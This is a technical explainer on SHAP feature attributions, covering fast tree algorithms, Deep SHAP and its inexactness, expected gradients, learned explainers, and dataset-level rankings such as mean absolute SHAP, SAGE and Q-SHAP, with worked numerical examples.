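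Lundberg and colleagues also grouped people by their attributions instead of their raw data, so that each group contained people whose predictions had similar explanations. They then merged the groups step by step and measured how well the group averages accounted for the model's outputs. SHAP values did better than Saabas's values on census data, and the difference was larger on data about Alzheimer's disease.

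### SHAP interaction values

A SHAP value combines what a feature contributes by itself with its share of any interactions. Lundberg and colleagues separate these parts using the Shapley interaction index from game theory. For two features $i$ and $j$ and a coalition $S$ without them, the interaction is the amount by which knowing $j$ changes the marginal contribution of $i$:

$$\nabla_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S).$$

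The SHAP interaction value is a weighted average of this quantity over coalitions, divided equally between the two features:

$$\Phi_{ij} = \frac{1}{2(M-1)} \sum_{S:\; i,j \notin S} \binom{M-2}{|S|}^{-1} \nabla_{ij}(S).$$

What remains of a feature's SHAP value after subtracting its interaction values is its main effect, $\Phi_{ii} = \phi_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \Phi_{ij}$.

In Model B, with both symptoms present, the interaction is 90 − 45 − 50 + 25 = 20, so each symptom gets 10. The main effects are 35 − 10 = 25 for cough and 30 − 10 = 20 for fever. Some other papers, including Nadel and Wettenstein's, define the interaction value without halving it, which gives 20 for the pair.

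Tree SHAP can compute SHAP interaction values by explaining the prediction twice for each feature $j$, once with $j$ always known and once with $j$ always missing. The interaction value $\Phi_{ij}$ is half the difference between the two SHAP values of feature $i$. Doing this for every feature takes $O(TMLD^2)$ steps.

Lundberg and colleagues applied Tree SHAP to a US mortality model trained on 14,407 people. Among those with a systolic blood pressure of 180, the SHAP value of blood pressure ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 on the model's log-hazard scale. The interaction values attributed most of this spread to age. High blood pressure raised the predicted risk more in younger people, which a single importance score for blood pressure would not reveal.

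### Faster algorithms

Several later algorithms compute the same values as Tree SHAP in less time. *Linear TreeShap* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) treats the totals for each coalition size as the coefficients of a polynomial. While Tree SHAP performs its UNWINDs separately at every leaf, Linear TreeShap adds up the polynomials of all the leaves below a split, then extracts the attributions from the sum. This reduces the running time per tree from $O(LD^2)$ to $O(LD)$. Linear TreeShap was the fastest method in tests on two datasets with trees of depth 2 to 18.

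Linear TreeShap's drawback is numerical error. It stores each polynomial as its values at a set of points, and computing the Shapley weights from those values involves inverting a matrix that can magnify rounding errors. Wettenstein and colleagues describe the method as numerically unstable for this reason, and list this as one of the trade-offs for its speed.

Woodelf, an algorithm by Nadel and Wettenstein, saves time when there are many cases to explain. For each leaf, it uses a string of zeros and ones to record which splits on the path to that leaf a case passes. All cases with the same string get the same attributions from that leaf, so Woodelf calculates them once and looks them up afterwards. It groups the background rows in the same way, so it doesn't have to compare every case with every row. The same procedure gives path-dependent values if the training shares replace the background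 counts.

Nadel and Wettenstein tested Woodelf on an XGBoost model that detects network intrusions, using trees of depth 6 (XGBoost's default), about 3 million cases to explain and 4.9 million background rows. They estimated that the SHAP package would need eight years to compute the interventional values. The best earlier method took 44 minutes, while Woodelf took 162 seconds on a CPU and 16 seconds on a GPU. For path-dependent values, the SHAP package took 51 minutes and Woodelf took 96 seconds on a CPU. Woodelf's preparatory work grows roughly as $3^D$, where $D$ is the tree depth, from 729 at depth 6 to about 43 million at depth 16, so it is poorly suited to very deep trees or small datasets.

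Quadrature-TreeSHAP replaces the list of coalition sizes with an integral. If every other feature is known with probability $p$, independently of the rest, then averaging a feature's expected marginal contribution over all $p$ from 0 to 1 gives its Shapley value. For a single leaf, this is

$$\phi_i = c\,(o_i - z_i) \int_0^1 \prod_{j \neq i} \big[p\,o_j + (1-p)\,z_j\big]\,dp.$$

For the leaf worth 90 in Model B, the integral of $(1+p)/2$ is 3/4, matching the table above. The function inside the integral is a polynomial, so Gauss–Legendre quadrature can integrate it exactly from its values at a few points. Eight points give the exact integral for a path with up to 16 different features. In Wettenstein and colleagues' tests, eight points also reduced the error to the level of ordinary rounding on much longer paths. Li and colleagues had already used this approach in TreeGrad-Shap, with more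 points for deeper trees. Quadrature-TreeSHAP fixes the number at eight and extends the method to interactions.

On 12 XGBoost models, Quadrature-TreeSHAP was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as Tree SHAP on a CPU, with a median of 3.84. For interactions between pairs of features, it was 3.8 to 58 times as fast on the ten models where Tree SHAP finished in time. It was also more accurate on deep trees. Beyond a depth of 32, Tree SHAP's values no longer reliably added up to the prediction, because the algorithm loses precision when it subtracts large, nearly equal numbers. Few users will notice this loss of precision at XGBoost's default depth. XGBoost has adopted Quadrature-TreeSHAP for CPUs, and the SHAP package calls XGBoost's code when it computes path-dependent values for XGBoost models.

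*QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same integral to any model that is a sum of products of single-feature functions, including trees. For path-dependent values, it evaluates the same function at the same points as Quadrature-TreeSHAP. Its main addition is an error bound, calculated in advance, that lets the program choose enough points to meet a tolerance set by the user. The bound does not cover rounding errors. It is most useful for models with far more features than a tree has on any path. For a survival model with 396,065 features, a tolerance of one millionth reduced the number of points from 198,033 to at most 53, and the time per prediction from 311 seconds to 0.36.

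The published speed tests use different models and hardware, so their speed-ups are not directly comparable. The table compares how the computation per tree grows in each case, excluding Woodelf's one-off preparation and the processing of background data.

| Algorithm | Cost per tree | Numerical error |
|---|---|---|
| Tree SHAP | $LD^2$ | Large in tests beyond depth 32 |
| Linear TreeShap | $LD$ | Can magnify rounding errors |
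| Woodelf | $LD$ | Uses an exact formula, so only rounding errors |
| Quadrature-TreeSHAP | $L$, with eight points | At the level of rounding in tests |
| QuadraSHAP | $L$ times the number of points | Within a chosen tolerance, apart from rounding |

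## Deep SHAP and other approximations for neural networks

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies an activation function to it, often the ReLU, which returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Tree SHAP is fast because each leaf depends only on the few features along its path. But a unit in a network can depend on every input, so most programs only approximate a network's SHAP values.

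### Why exact values are hard to compute

SHAP values add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, so a fast way to compute them would also give a network's average output quickly. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that the two tasks are equally hard when the features are independent.

Even the average output can be hard to compute. A network with yes-or-no inputs can encode a logical formula, returning 1 when the inputs satisfy it and 0 otherwise. If all inputs are equally likely, we can calculate the number of solutions from the average output, and nobody knows a fast way to count solutions for every formula. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) uses this argument to prove that computing SHAP values is #P-hard (at least as hard as a large class of counting problems), even for a network with one hidden layer and two-valued activations.

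Replacing the background data with a single reference case removes the need to average, but computing exact Shapley values can still be hard. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, prove that it remains hard for several types of neural network and for tree ensembles that classify by majority vote, though not for tree ensembles that add up numbers. These worst-case results make a fast exact method for all networks very unlikely, but the computation may still be easy for some networks.

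### DeepLIFT's multipliers

Deep SHAP builds on DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje designed to avoid a weakness of gradients (*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, 2017). A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as an input changes slightly, so it can be zero even when the input has contributed to the output. For example, the output of a network that computes $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ rises from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 1), but both gradients are zero at (1, 1) because the ReLU's input is negative there.

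DeepLIFT runs the network twice, once on the case and once on a reference input, such as an all-black image. It then explains the difference between the two outputs. Let $\Delta x$ be the difference in a unit's value between the two runs, and $C(x, t)$ the part of the difference in a later unit $t$ that DeepLIFT credits to $x$. The multiplier is the credit per unit of difference:

$$m(x, t) = \frac{C(x, t)}{\Delta x}.$$

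For a weighted sum, the multiplier of each input is its weight. For an activation function that turns $x$ into $y$, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to $\Delta y / \Delta x$. A chain rule then combines the layers. If the inputs $x_i$ affect the output $z$ through the units $y_j$,

$$m(x_i, z) = \sum_j m(x_i, y_j)\, m(y_j, z).$$

An input's attribution is its multiplier times its difference from the reference. In the example, with (0, 0) as the reference, the sum inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, so the ReLU's multiplier is 1/2. The weights before and after it are both −1, so each input has a multiplier of 1/2 and an attribution of 1/2, which is also its Shapley value. The attributions always add up to the difference in output because each rule distributes the whole difference at its unit. One backward pass through the network computes all the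 attributions.

### From DeepLIFT to Deep SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* replaces DeepLIFT's hand-made rules with the SHAP values of each small component of the network. If $\phi_i$ is the SHAP value of input $i$ to a component, its multiplier is $\phi_i / (x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$. Deep SHAP passes these multipliers backward using DeepLIFT's chain rule. For weighted sums and for activation functions with one input, the method reproduces DeepLIFT's weights and its Rescale rule.

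The change matters for max units, which return the largest of their inputs and are common in image networks. Shrikumar and colleagues had used the gradient here, which gives all the credit to the largest input, and left a better rule as an open question. The exact Shapley values are easy to find when all the reference values are zero. Suppose the inputs are 6, 5 and 3. Any of the three could raise the maximum from 0 to 3, so each gets a third of that rise. Only the first two could raise it from 3 to 5, so they split those 2 equally, and the first gets the last 1 alone. The values are 3, 2 and 1, and the multipliers are 3/6, 2/5 and 1/3. For inputs sorted as $a_1 \ge a_2 \ge \dots \ge a_M$, with $a_{M+1} = 0$, the general formula is

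$$\phi_i = \sum_{j=i}^{M} \frac{a_j - a_{j+1}}{j}.$$

Lundberg and Lee also sort the inputs, and their algorithm takes on the order of $M^2$ steps instead of $M2^M$.

The 2017 version of Deep SHAP used the average input as its only reference, which is correct for linear models but not in general. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, prove that one should instead explain the prediction relative to each background row separately and average the results. A single reference can also hide features. If the reference image is all black, a black pixel gets no credit, however much the network relies on it, because it doesn't differ from the reference. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* shows this bias in an image classifier, and finds that averaging the explanations over 1,000 random training images as references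 gives dark pixels a more sensible share of the credit.

The same chain rule can link different models. If a bank's model uses a credit score from another company, the two can explain a prediction without revealing their models to each other. The bank computes the score's attribution and sends it to the other company, which divides it among the score's inputs.

### Where the chain rule fails

Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) point out in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* that Shapley values do not in general obey a chain rule. A network with two inputs and one unit is enough to show this, for example with the output $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, the case (1, −2) and the reference (0, 0).

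The sum inside the ReLU changes from 0 to −1, but the output is 0 in both runs. The ReLU's multiplier is therefore 0/−1 = 0, so Deep SHAP attributes 0 to both inputs. To find the Shapley values, we add the inputs one at a time and average their effects over both orders. If $x_1$ comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and $x_2$ then lowers it back to 0. If $x_2$ comes first, neither input changes the output. The Shapley values are therefore 0.5 for $x_1$ and −0.5 for $x_2$.

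The example shows that Deep SHAP can be inexact even for a network of linear and ReLU layers with a single fixed baseline. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly state in their 2026 taxonomy that it is exact under these conditions. Deep SHAP would be exact if every ReLU stayed on, or stayed off, for all mixtures of the case and the reference, because the network would then be linear across those mixtures. Checking that the attributions add up doesn't reveal the error, since 0 and 0 have the same sum as 0.5 and −0.5. Deep SHAP's developers, Chen and colleagues, called the linear backward step "clearly an approximation" in 2019.

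DeepLIFT has a second rule, RevealCancel, that handles this example correctly. It groups the positive and negative contributions to a unit, computes the Shapley values of the two groups, and divides each group's value among its members in proportion to their contributions. With more inputs, the rule only approximates the Shapley values. For $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3)$ at (3, 1, −3), with a reference of zeros, the results are as follows.

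| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1.83 | 0.83 | −1.67 |
| Deep SHAP (Rescale rule) | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| RevealCancel | 1.88 | 0.63 | −1.50 |

Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on a ReLU of four inputs with 100 random cases. A modified RevealCancel came much closer to the exact values than Rescale did, and somewhat closer than the original RevealCancel.

The zeros that Rescale produces are sometimes desirable. Shrikumar and colleagues argue that if a unit stays off because its inputs are only noise, those inputs should get no credit. In their experiments on simulated DNA, using Rescale in the early layers and RevealCancel in the later one gave less noisy results than using RevealCancel throughout.

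A zero from Deep SHAP, however, does not justify dropping an input. In the two-input example, resetting both inputs to 0 leaves the output at 0, but resetting only $x_2$ raises it to 1. Both inputs will rank too low if such a unit is off in most of the data, and too high in cases like (3, 1, −3). An analyst can check the features near the selection cut-off by explaining a few hundred cases with a slower method such as Kernel SHAP.

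Ancona and colleagues propose a more accurate alternative called DASP. For each coalition size, it treats the coalition as random, models the sum entering each first-layer unit as a normal random variable, and carries the mean and variance forward through the layers. The difference between the expected outputs with and without a feature, averaged over coalition sizes, approximates the feature's Shapley value. According to the review *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), DASP is less biased than DeepLIFT, but the number of network runs it needs can grow with the square of the number of features. It is still biased because it assumes the inputs to each layer are independent, which is untrue after the first layer.

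### Expected gradients

Gradients can still be useful if one averages them over many points instead of relying on the case alone. Expected gradients, which some software calls GradientSHAP, draws a random background row $x'$ and a random point on the straight line from $x'$ to the case $x$. It multiplies the gradient at that point by the feature's distance from its background value, then averages over many draws. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) gives the formula as

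$$\phi_i^{\text{EG}} = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\right],$$

where $\alpha$ is uniform between 0 and 1. With a single reference, the method reduces to an older one called integrated gradients.

Sarpong and Commey describe this as an estimator of the expected Shapley value, but with more draws it converges instead to the Aumann–Shapley value averaged over the background data. The Shapley value is calculated by switching features one at a time from their background values to their values in the case being explained. The Aumann–Shapley value is calculated by moving all the features together in tiny steps and crediting each feature with its share of the change in the prediction at every step.

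Expected gradients and Shapley values can disagree even for simple functions. Take $f = x_1 x_2^2$ at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference. The output is 0 unless both features are known, so the Shapley values are 1/2 each. Along the straight line from the reference to (1, 1), both features equal $\alpha$. The gradients are $\alpha^2$ for $x_1$ and $2\alpha^2$ for $x_2$, which average to 1/3 and 2/3. The methods agree for functions that are linear in each feature separately, such as $x_1 x_2$. In the ReLU example, the gradient is zero along the line from (0, 0) to (1, −2), so expected gradients gives 0 and 0, as Deep SHAP does.

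The Aumann–Shapley value still has axioms of its own, and unlike Deep SHAP it depends only on the function a network computes, not on how the layers compute it. But Ancona and colleagues note that the theory behind it assumes infinitely many players with negligible individual effects, and they doubt how well this fits models with a limited number of features that each have large effects.

### Learned explainers

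Deep SHAP and expected gradients start afresh for every case. Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert (2021), in *FastSHAP*, instead train a second network, the explainer, that takes a case as input and outputs all its SHAP values in one pass. The training needs no exact SHAP values. It uses the regression behind Kernel SHAP, but fits one explainer to many cases at once. If $\phi_i(x)$ is the explainer's output for feature $i$, the training minimises the average of

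$$\Big[v_x(S) - v_x(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i(x)\Big]^2$$

over random cases $x$ and over coalitions $S$ drawn in proportion to the Shapley kernel.

As in Kernel SHAP, the SHAP values give the smallest error among outputs with the correct total, so training moves the explainer's outputs towards them. FastSHAP makes the outputs add up to that total by dividing any remaining gap equally among the features.

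Jethani and colleagues report speed-ups of orders of magnitude over methods that explain each case separately. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* adds that training the explainer takes a lot of computation upfront, that its values are imperfect, and that they differ between training runs. Ranking features requires explanations for a whole dataset, so the upfront computation may be worthwhile. However, if the explainer underrates a feature in most cases, averaging over more cases won't correct the ranking.

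*Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021) changes the prediction model itself, so that each hidden unit has only a few inputs, typically two to four. Shapley values for such small units take little computation. With one hidden layer, the attributions are exact, but the network predicts less accurately than an ordinary deep network. Deeper versions predict better, but their attributions are approximate.

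### Tests on images and against exact values

In 2017 Lundberg and Lee tested attributions on a network that recognises handwritten digits. For 20 images of an 8, they removed the 20% of pixels each method picked as most likely to turn the 8 into a 3, and measured how far the network's log-odds shifted. They report that methods closer to the Shapley values did better. But they computed the SHAP values with Kernel SHAP, using 50,000 samples per image, so the test provides little evidence about Deep SHAP. They also used SHAP and LIME to explain the network's final output, but DeepLIFT to explain the layer before it. Shrikumar and colleagues had run a similar test on 1,000 images, in which RevealCancel beat the gradient-based methods, and replacing it with Rescale made the results worse.

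*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* tested Deep SHAP on a network whose outputs fed a tree ensemble that recognised zeros. Removing the 10% of pixels that Deep SHAP ranked highest changed the predictions more than removing those ranked highest by Kernel SHAP or LIME, and about as much as removing those ranked highest by Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method. Deep SHAP was also at least ten times as fast as each of the other three methods. Such tests measure whether the chosen pixels matter to the network, and a method can choose pixels that matter without estimating their Shapley values accurately.

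Comparing estimates with exact Shapley values was long feasible only for networks with about 20 to 25 inputs. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) extends this range with an algorithm that computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the values. It divides the coalitions into groups, bounds a feature's marginal contribution within each group, and splits groups until the bounds are narrow enough. For $x_1$ in the ReLU example, the first bounds are 0 and 1. The algorithm then splits the coalitions by whether they contain $x_2$. The marginal contribution of $x_1$ is exactly 1 in the group without $x_2$ and 0 in the group with it. Each group has a weight of 1/2, so the Shapley value is 0.5.

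If a network is linear within a large group of coalitions, the algorithm can process the whole group at once. For a digit-recognition network with the image cut into 64 patches, it found the exact Shapley values in 34 seconds, although there are more than $10^{19}$ coalitions. On tabular data, it found exact values for up to 25 features. The computing time also depends on the type of network. On one dataset, exact values took 25 seconds for a ReLU network, 199 seconds for one with residual connections (which let signals skip layers), and 670 seconds for one with the smoother tanh activation.

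For a dataset with 60 features, the algorithm took 13 seconds to bound each Shapley value to within 10% of the network's output, but did not reach 1% within ten minutes. If 60 features shared the output equally, each would get less than 2% of it, so the 10% bounds would leave most of a feature ranking undecided.

Boetius and colleagues also used their exact Shapley values to test estimators on neural networks. Leverage SHAP was more accurate than Kernel SHAP, as in earlier tests. The accuracy of Tree MSR, the best estimator in Witter and colleagues' comparison, varied widely between datasets. Its decision trees may approximate some networks poorly, so its accuracy on other models may not carry over to networks.

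With tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, an analyst can value a coalition of features by deleting the other columns and running the model again, instead of filling in missing values. This works because these networks, pretrained on many artificial datasets, read a new table's training rows as part of their input and predict without further training. The method gives the older Shapley regression values, which normally require retraining, but each coalition still needs a run over the whole table.

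### Selecting a network's inputs

Chen and colleagues tested how well Deep SHAP ranks the inputs of a neural network feeding a tree ensemble, using 1,000 simulated cases with 60 features. The features formed 20 groups of three, with correlations of 0.99 within each group, and only one feature per group affected the target. The researchers set every feature to its mean, then restored the features in order of absolute attribution and measured how quickly the predictions improved. Deep SHAP did slightly better than Kernel SHAP with 2,000 samples and Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method with 4,000, a difference Chen and colleagues attribute partly to sampling noise.

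This experiment kept the model fixed, so it shows which inputs that model relied on. To choose inputs for a new network, one would have to train it on each candidate set and compare the errors.

In scientific work, the ranking of features may itself be the result. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* used Deep SHAP to rank genes in two networks, one predicting Alzheimer's disease and the other the stage of breast tumours. The networks were accurate, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.959 and 0.932 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). The top genes included SERPINA3, which earlier studies had linked to prion diseases, and UBE2C, which they had linked to tumour size. These matches make the rankings plausible but are weak evidence, because a literature search can find support for many genes. The paper recommends Deep SHAP for debugging and for finding leads for further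 study, but favours exact methods or interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

Attributions can also guide feature selection during training, much as the lasso's penalty does. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) adds a penalty based on expected gradients to a network's loss. This is practical because each training step needs only a few random draws. In predicting patients' deaths, a penalty favouring sparse attributions produced a network that relied on fewer features and predicted better when training data were limited. Unlike the lasso, a penalty on attributions need not set any weight to exactly zero, so the analyst still has to decide which small attributions to ignore.

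## From single predictions to a ranking of features

Explaining every case in a dataset produces a table of SHAP values, with one row per case and one column per feature. To rank the features, an analyst has to reduce each column to a single number, usually the average absolute value. This number measures how far a feature moves the model's output, but not whether it makes the predictions more accurate.

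### The mean absolute SHAP value

If $\phi_i(x^{(k)})$ is the SHAP value of feature $i$ for case $k$, the feature's mean absolute SHAP value over $n$ cases is

$$I_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \big|\phi_i(x^{(k)})\big|.$$

Without the absolute values, positive and negative effects would cancel in the average. In a linear model, the SHAP value $\beta_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$ averages to zero over the background data, no matter how large the coefficient is. Conditional SHAP values average to zero in any model, because every coalition's value, averaged over all cases, equals the average prediction.

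Lundberg and colleagues write that averaging over a dataset retains the theoretical guarantees of SHAP values. This is true for averages of signed values but not of absolute values. Suppose a change to the model raises a feature's marginal contributions and moves its SHAP value for one case from −3 to −1. The value has risen, as consistency requires, but its absolute value has fallen from 3 to 1. Mean absolute values also don't add up to the model's output or accuracy.

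Scientists use this average in many fields. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, list ten examples from 2022 to 2024: four from the physical sciences, three from environmental science and three from medicine. Five of them single out a subset of features. One study of wastewater treatment took the top 4 of 32 features, and one of physiological age took the top 20 of 48. A study of alcohol misuse kept the brain-image features that scored at least twice the average. These are only examples, so they don't show what share of papers rank features this way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that scientists often mention feature selection as a possibility but are careful about doing it, and mostly use the ranking to decide which features to examine further.

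### Summary plots and what the average hides

A SHAP summary plot shows each feature's SHAP values for all cases instead of their average. Each feature has a row, and each case is a dot in that row, placed according to its SHAP value. Dots pile up where many cases have similar SHAP values, and their colour shows whether the feature's own value is high or low. A reader can see the direction and size of an effect and how many cases it applies to.

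In Lundberg and colleagues' mortality model, age had the largest average effect and sex the second largest. Men's predicted log-hazard was about 0.6 higher than women's, roughly the same as the effect of being seven years older. Blood protein had a low average effect, but its SHAP values had a long right tail because very high levels greatly raised the predicted risk for a few people. Many medical measurements had such a tail, always towards higher risk.

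Averaging absolute SHAP values can hide a large effect on a few patients. Suppose a rare condition affects 1% of patients and adds 10 days to their predicted hospital stay, while an unrelated feature affects half of them and adds 0.4 days. The SHAP value of the condition is 9.9 for patients who have it and −0.1 for everyone else, so its mean absolute value is 0.198. The common feature has values of ±0.2, so it ranks slightly higher, at 0.200. If the analyst averaged the squared values instead, the condition would score 0.99 and the common feature 0.04.

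### A large effect can be a harmful one

Suppose the true relationship is $y = 2x_1$, but the fitted model is $f = 2x_1 + 0.5x_2$, where the features are independent standard normal variables. The SHAP values are $2x_1$ and $0.5x_2$, with mean absolute values of about 1.60 and 0.40.

With neither feature known, the model predicts 0 and its mean squared error is 4. Learning $x_1$ reduces the error by 4 and learning $x_2$ increases it by 0.25, regardless of which comes first. The features' contributions to reducing the error are therefore 4 and −0.25, although $x_2$ has a fifth of the total mean absolute SHAP value.

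Ranking features by mean absolute SHAP value can put them in the wrong order. If both the truth and the model also contained a term $0.3x_3$, the third feature would reduce the error by 0.09, but its mean absolute SHAP value would be only 0.24. The harmful $x_2$ would rank above the useful $x_3$.

### SAGE: dividing the reduction in loss

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, propose a measure that makes this distinction. SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE) has three steps:

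1. Define the model's prediction for a coalition $S$ as its expected output given the known features, $f_S(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$.
2. Set the value of the coalition to the amount by which these predictions reduce the expected loss $\ell$, compared with always predicting the average:
$$v_f(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\emptyset, Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\big].$$
3. Divide $v_f(N)$, the reduction achieved with all features, by the Shapley formula.

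In the example above, the SAGE values are 4 and −0.25. By additivity, a SAGE value is also the average of the feature's SHAP values for the loss on individual cases. The average uses signed values, not absolute values, because a positive value always means that the feature helped.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe explanation methods by how they remove features, which model behaviour they explain, and how they summarise the results. SHAP and SAGE can remove features and summarise results in the same way, but SHAP explains a single prediction, while SAGE explains the model's loss over a dataset.

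Explaining the loss for every case and then averaging takes a lot of computation. The SAGE program instead applies permutation sampling to the loss and draws a new case for each random order. This works because errors in single explanations cancel out in the average. In Covert and colleagues' tests, the case-by-case approach needed 100 to 10,000 times as many model runs to get the same values.

The definition uses the conditional expectation, but the program fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, so its results can differ from the defined values when features are correlated. If the model is the best possible predictor and the loss is squared error, conditional SAGE values divide the explained variance among the features. The Shapley values in the river example are SAGE values of this kind, so SAGE too can give a redundant feature a positive value.

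Covert and colleagues tested whether the summed importance scores of a set of features predict how well a model performs after retraining on that set. They used several thousand feature sets for each of five datasets. SAGE scores had the highest correlation with performance on three datasets and were close to the best on the other two. The lead was often tiny, such as 0.994 against 0.992 for permutation importance on bank-marketing data. Scores from leaving out one feature at a time and retraining did much worse on the two datasets with the most features, where their correlations were about zero and −0.45. The test did not include mean absolute SHAP values.

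### Dividing R² in boosted trees

$R^2$ is the share of the target's variance that a model explains. In the two-feature example, dividing the SAGE values by the target's variance, which is 4, gives $R^2$ shares of 1 and −0.0625, which add up to the model's $R^2$ of 0.9375.

Jiang, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Fast Calculation of Feature Contributions in Boosting Trees*, compute such shares without sampling. Their method, Q-SHAP, starts by expanding the squared error for a case with target $y$ and prediction $m$ into $y^2 - 2ym + m^2$. The first term is the same for every coalition, so only the other two matter. If $T_{1,ij}$ is the SHAP value of feature $j$ for the prediction in case $i$, and $T_{2,ij}$ is its Shapley value for the squared prediction, the feature's share is

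$$\phi_j^{R^2} = \frac{1}{Q_\emptyset}\sum_i \big(2y_i\,T_{1,ij} - T_{2,ij}\big),$$

where $Q_\emptyset$ is the total squared error from always predicting the mean.

Tree SHAP already provides $T_1$. For $T_2$, Q-SHAP uses the fact that a tree's prediction for a coalition is a sum over leaves, so its square is a sum over pairs of leaves. Each pair's term depends only on the features along the paths to those two leaves. For a tree with $L$ leaves and depth $D$, the calculation takes on the order of $L^2D^2$ steps per case.

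In boosting, each tree corrects the errors left by the trees before it. Q-SHAP divides each tree's reduction in error among the features separately and adds up the results, so it doesn't have to consider pairs of trees. However, the shares then depend on the order of the trees. Suppose two features and the target are all equal, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The first tree predicts half the target using $x_1$, and the second predicts the other half using $x_2$. The error falls from 1 to 1/4 and then to 0, so Q-SHAP gives $x_1$ a share of 0.75 and $x_2$ a share of 0.25. If we instead treat the two trees as a single model and replace missing features with their averages, either feature alone reduces the error to 1/4, and each gets a Shapley value of 0.5. Q-SHAP's shares always add up to $R^2$, but they are not necessarily the Shapley values of the whole ensemble.

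Jiang and colleagues tested Q-SHAP on simulated data with independent features, where this problem is less likely to matter. With 1,000 cases and 100 features, three of which affected the target linearly, Q-SHAP overestimated the total $R^2$ by 0.031 on average, and SAGE underestimated it by 0.053. Q-SHAP was generally hundreds of times faster. For a model of prostate-cancer severity with 100 genes, Q-SHAP took 128 seconds and SAGE took 43 minutes.

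*qshap* (Jiang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) presents a software package that works with XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. The package has a faster algorithm for symmetric trees, in which all splits at the same depth use the same feature. Cases that reach the same leaf of such a tree have identical values, so the package computes them only once. It took 0.14 seconds to process 100,000 cases with 100 trees. The package can also plot the sorted shares so users can look for a point where they level off, but choosing a cut-off is still a judgement.

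### Comparison with gain and permutation importance

The four measures below give different pictures of the same model, $f = 2x_1 + 0.5x_2$, when the truth is $2x_1$.

| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| Permutation importance | 8 | 0 |
| SAGE value | 4 | −0.25 |
| Share of $R^2$ | 1 | −0.0625 |

Shuffling $x_1$ removes its information and puts a misleading number in its place, so the error rises from 0.25 to 8.25. Shuffling $x_2$ replaces one harmful number with another and leaves the error at 0.25. Permutation importance therefore shows that $x_2$ is useless, but not that the model would do better without the $x_2$ term.

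Gain is inconsistent, and it would not reveal the harm either. A tree normally makes a split only if the split reduces the training loss, so any feature the trees use gets a positive score.

Lundberg and colleagues compared four feature rankings on 1,000 simulated datasets with 200 independent features, some of which determined the outcome through strong three-way interactions. They trained either a single tree or an ensemble of ten, and counted how many true features appeared at the top of each ranking. Mean absolute SHAP values and average SHAP values of the loss both recovered more true features than gain or permutation importance in every setting. The test suited SHAP because permutation importance can miss complex interactions and because none of the features were redundant. The models were also much smaller than those most analysts use.

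### Choices that change a ranking

Loss-based rankings can reveal overfitting, but only on held-out data. Suppose $x_2$ has a coefficient of 0.5 only because noise in the training sample makes that value fit best. On the training data, $x_2$ then reduces the squared error by about 0.25, while on new data it increases it by 0.25. Its mean absolute SHAP value is about 0.40 on both, because SHAP values do not use the target. The main example in *qshap*, a model of Californian house prices, uses the training data, so its $R^2$ shares measure fit to that data, not performance on new cases.

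A feature's usefulness can also change over time. Lundberg and colleagues used one year of data to train a model to predict how long hospital procedures would take, then followed it for three more years. A feature marking a type of heart procedure reduced the model's loss at first but was increasing it by the end, as new equipment and staffing made the procedure faster.

**Log-odds or probability.** Boosted classifiers add up their trees' outputs on the log-odds scale, so Tree SHAP usually explains log-odds. Explaining probabilities instead can reverse a ranking. For example, a dataset might contain two equally common groups of patients. In the low-risk group, feature A raises the log-odds from −6 to −4, and in the medium-risk group, feature B raises them from −0.5 to 0.5. If A and B are equally common and independent, A's mean absolute SHAP value is twice B's. On the probability scale, though,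 A raises the risk from 0.2% to 1.8% and B raises it from 38% to 62%, so B's value is about 16 times A's.

The ranking depends on which cases are in the sample and how many there are. A feature that matters only for sick patients will rank higher in a sample where half the patients are sick than in one where 1% are. Small samples also add noise. In the example of the rare condition, a random sample of 100 patients has a 37% chance of including nobody with the condition, which would reduce the mean absolute SHAP value of the condition's feature from 0.198 to 0.1. With two such patients in the sample, it would be about 0.3, well above the common feature's 0.2.

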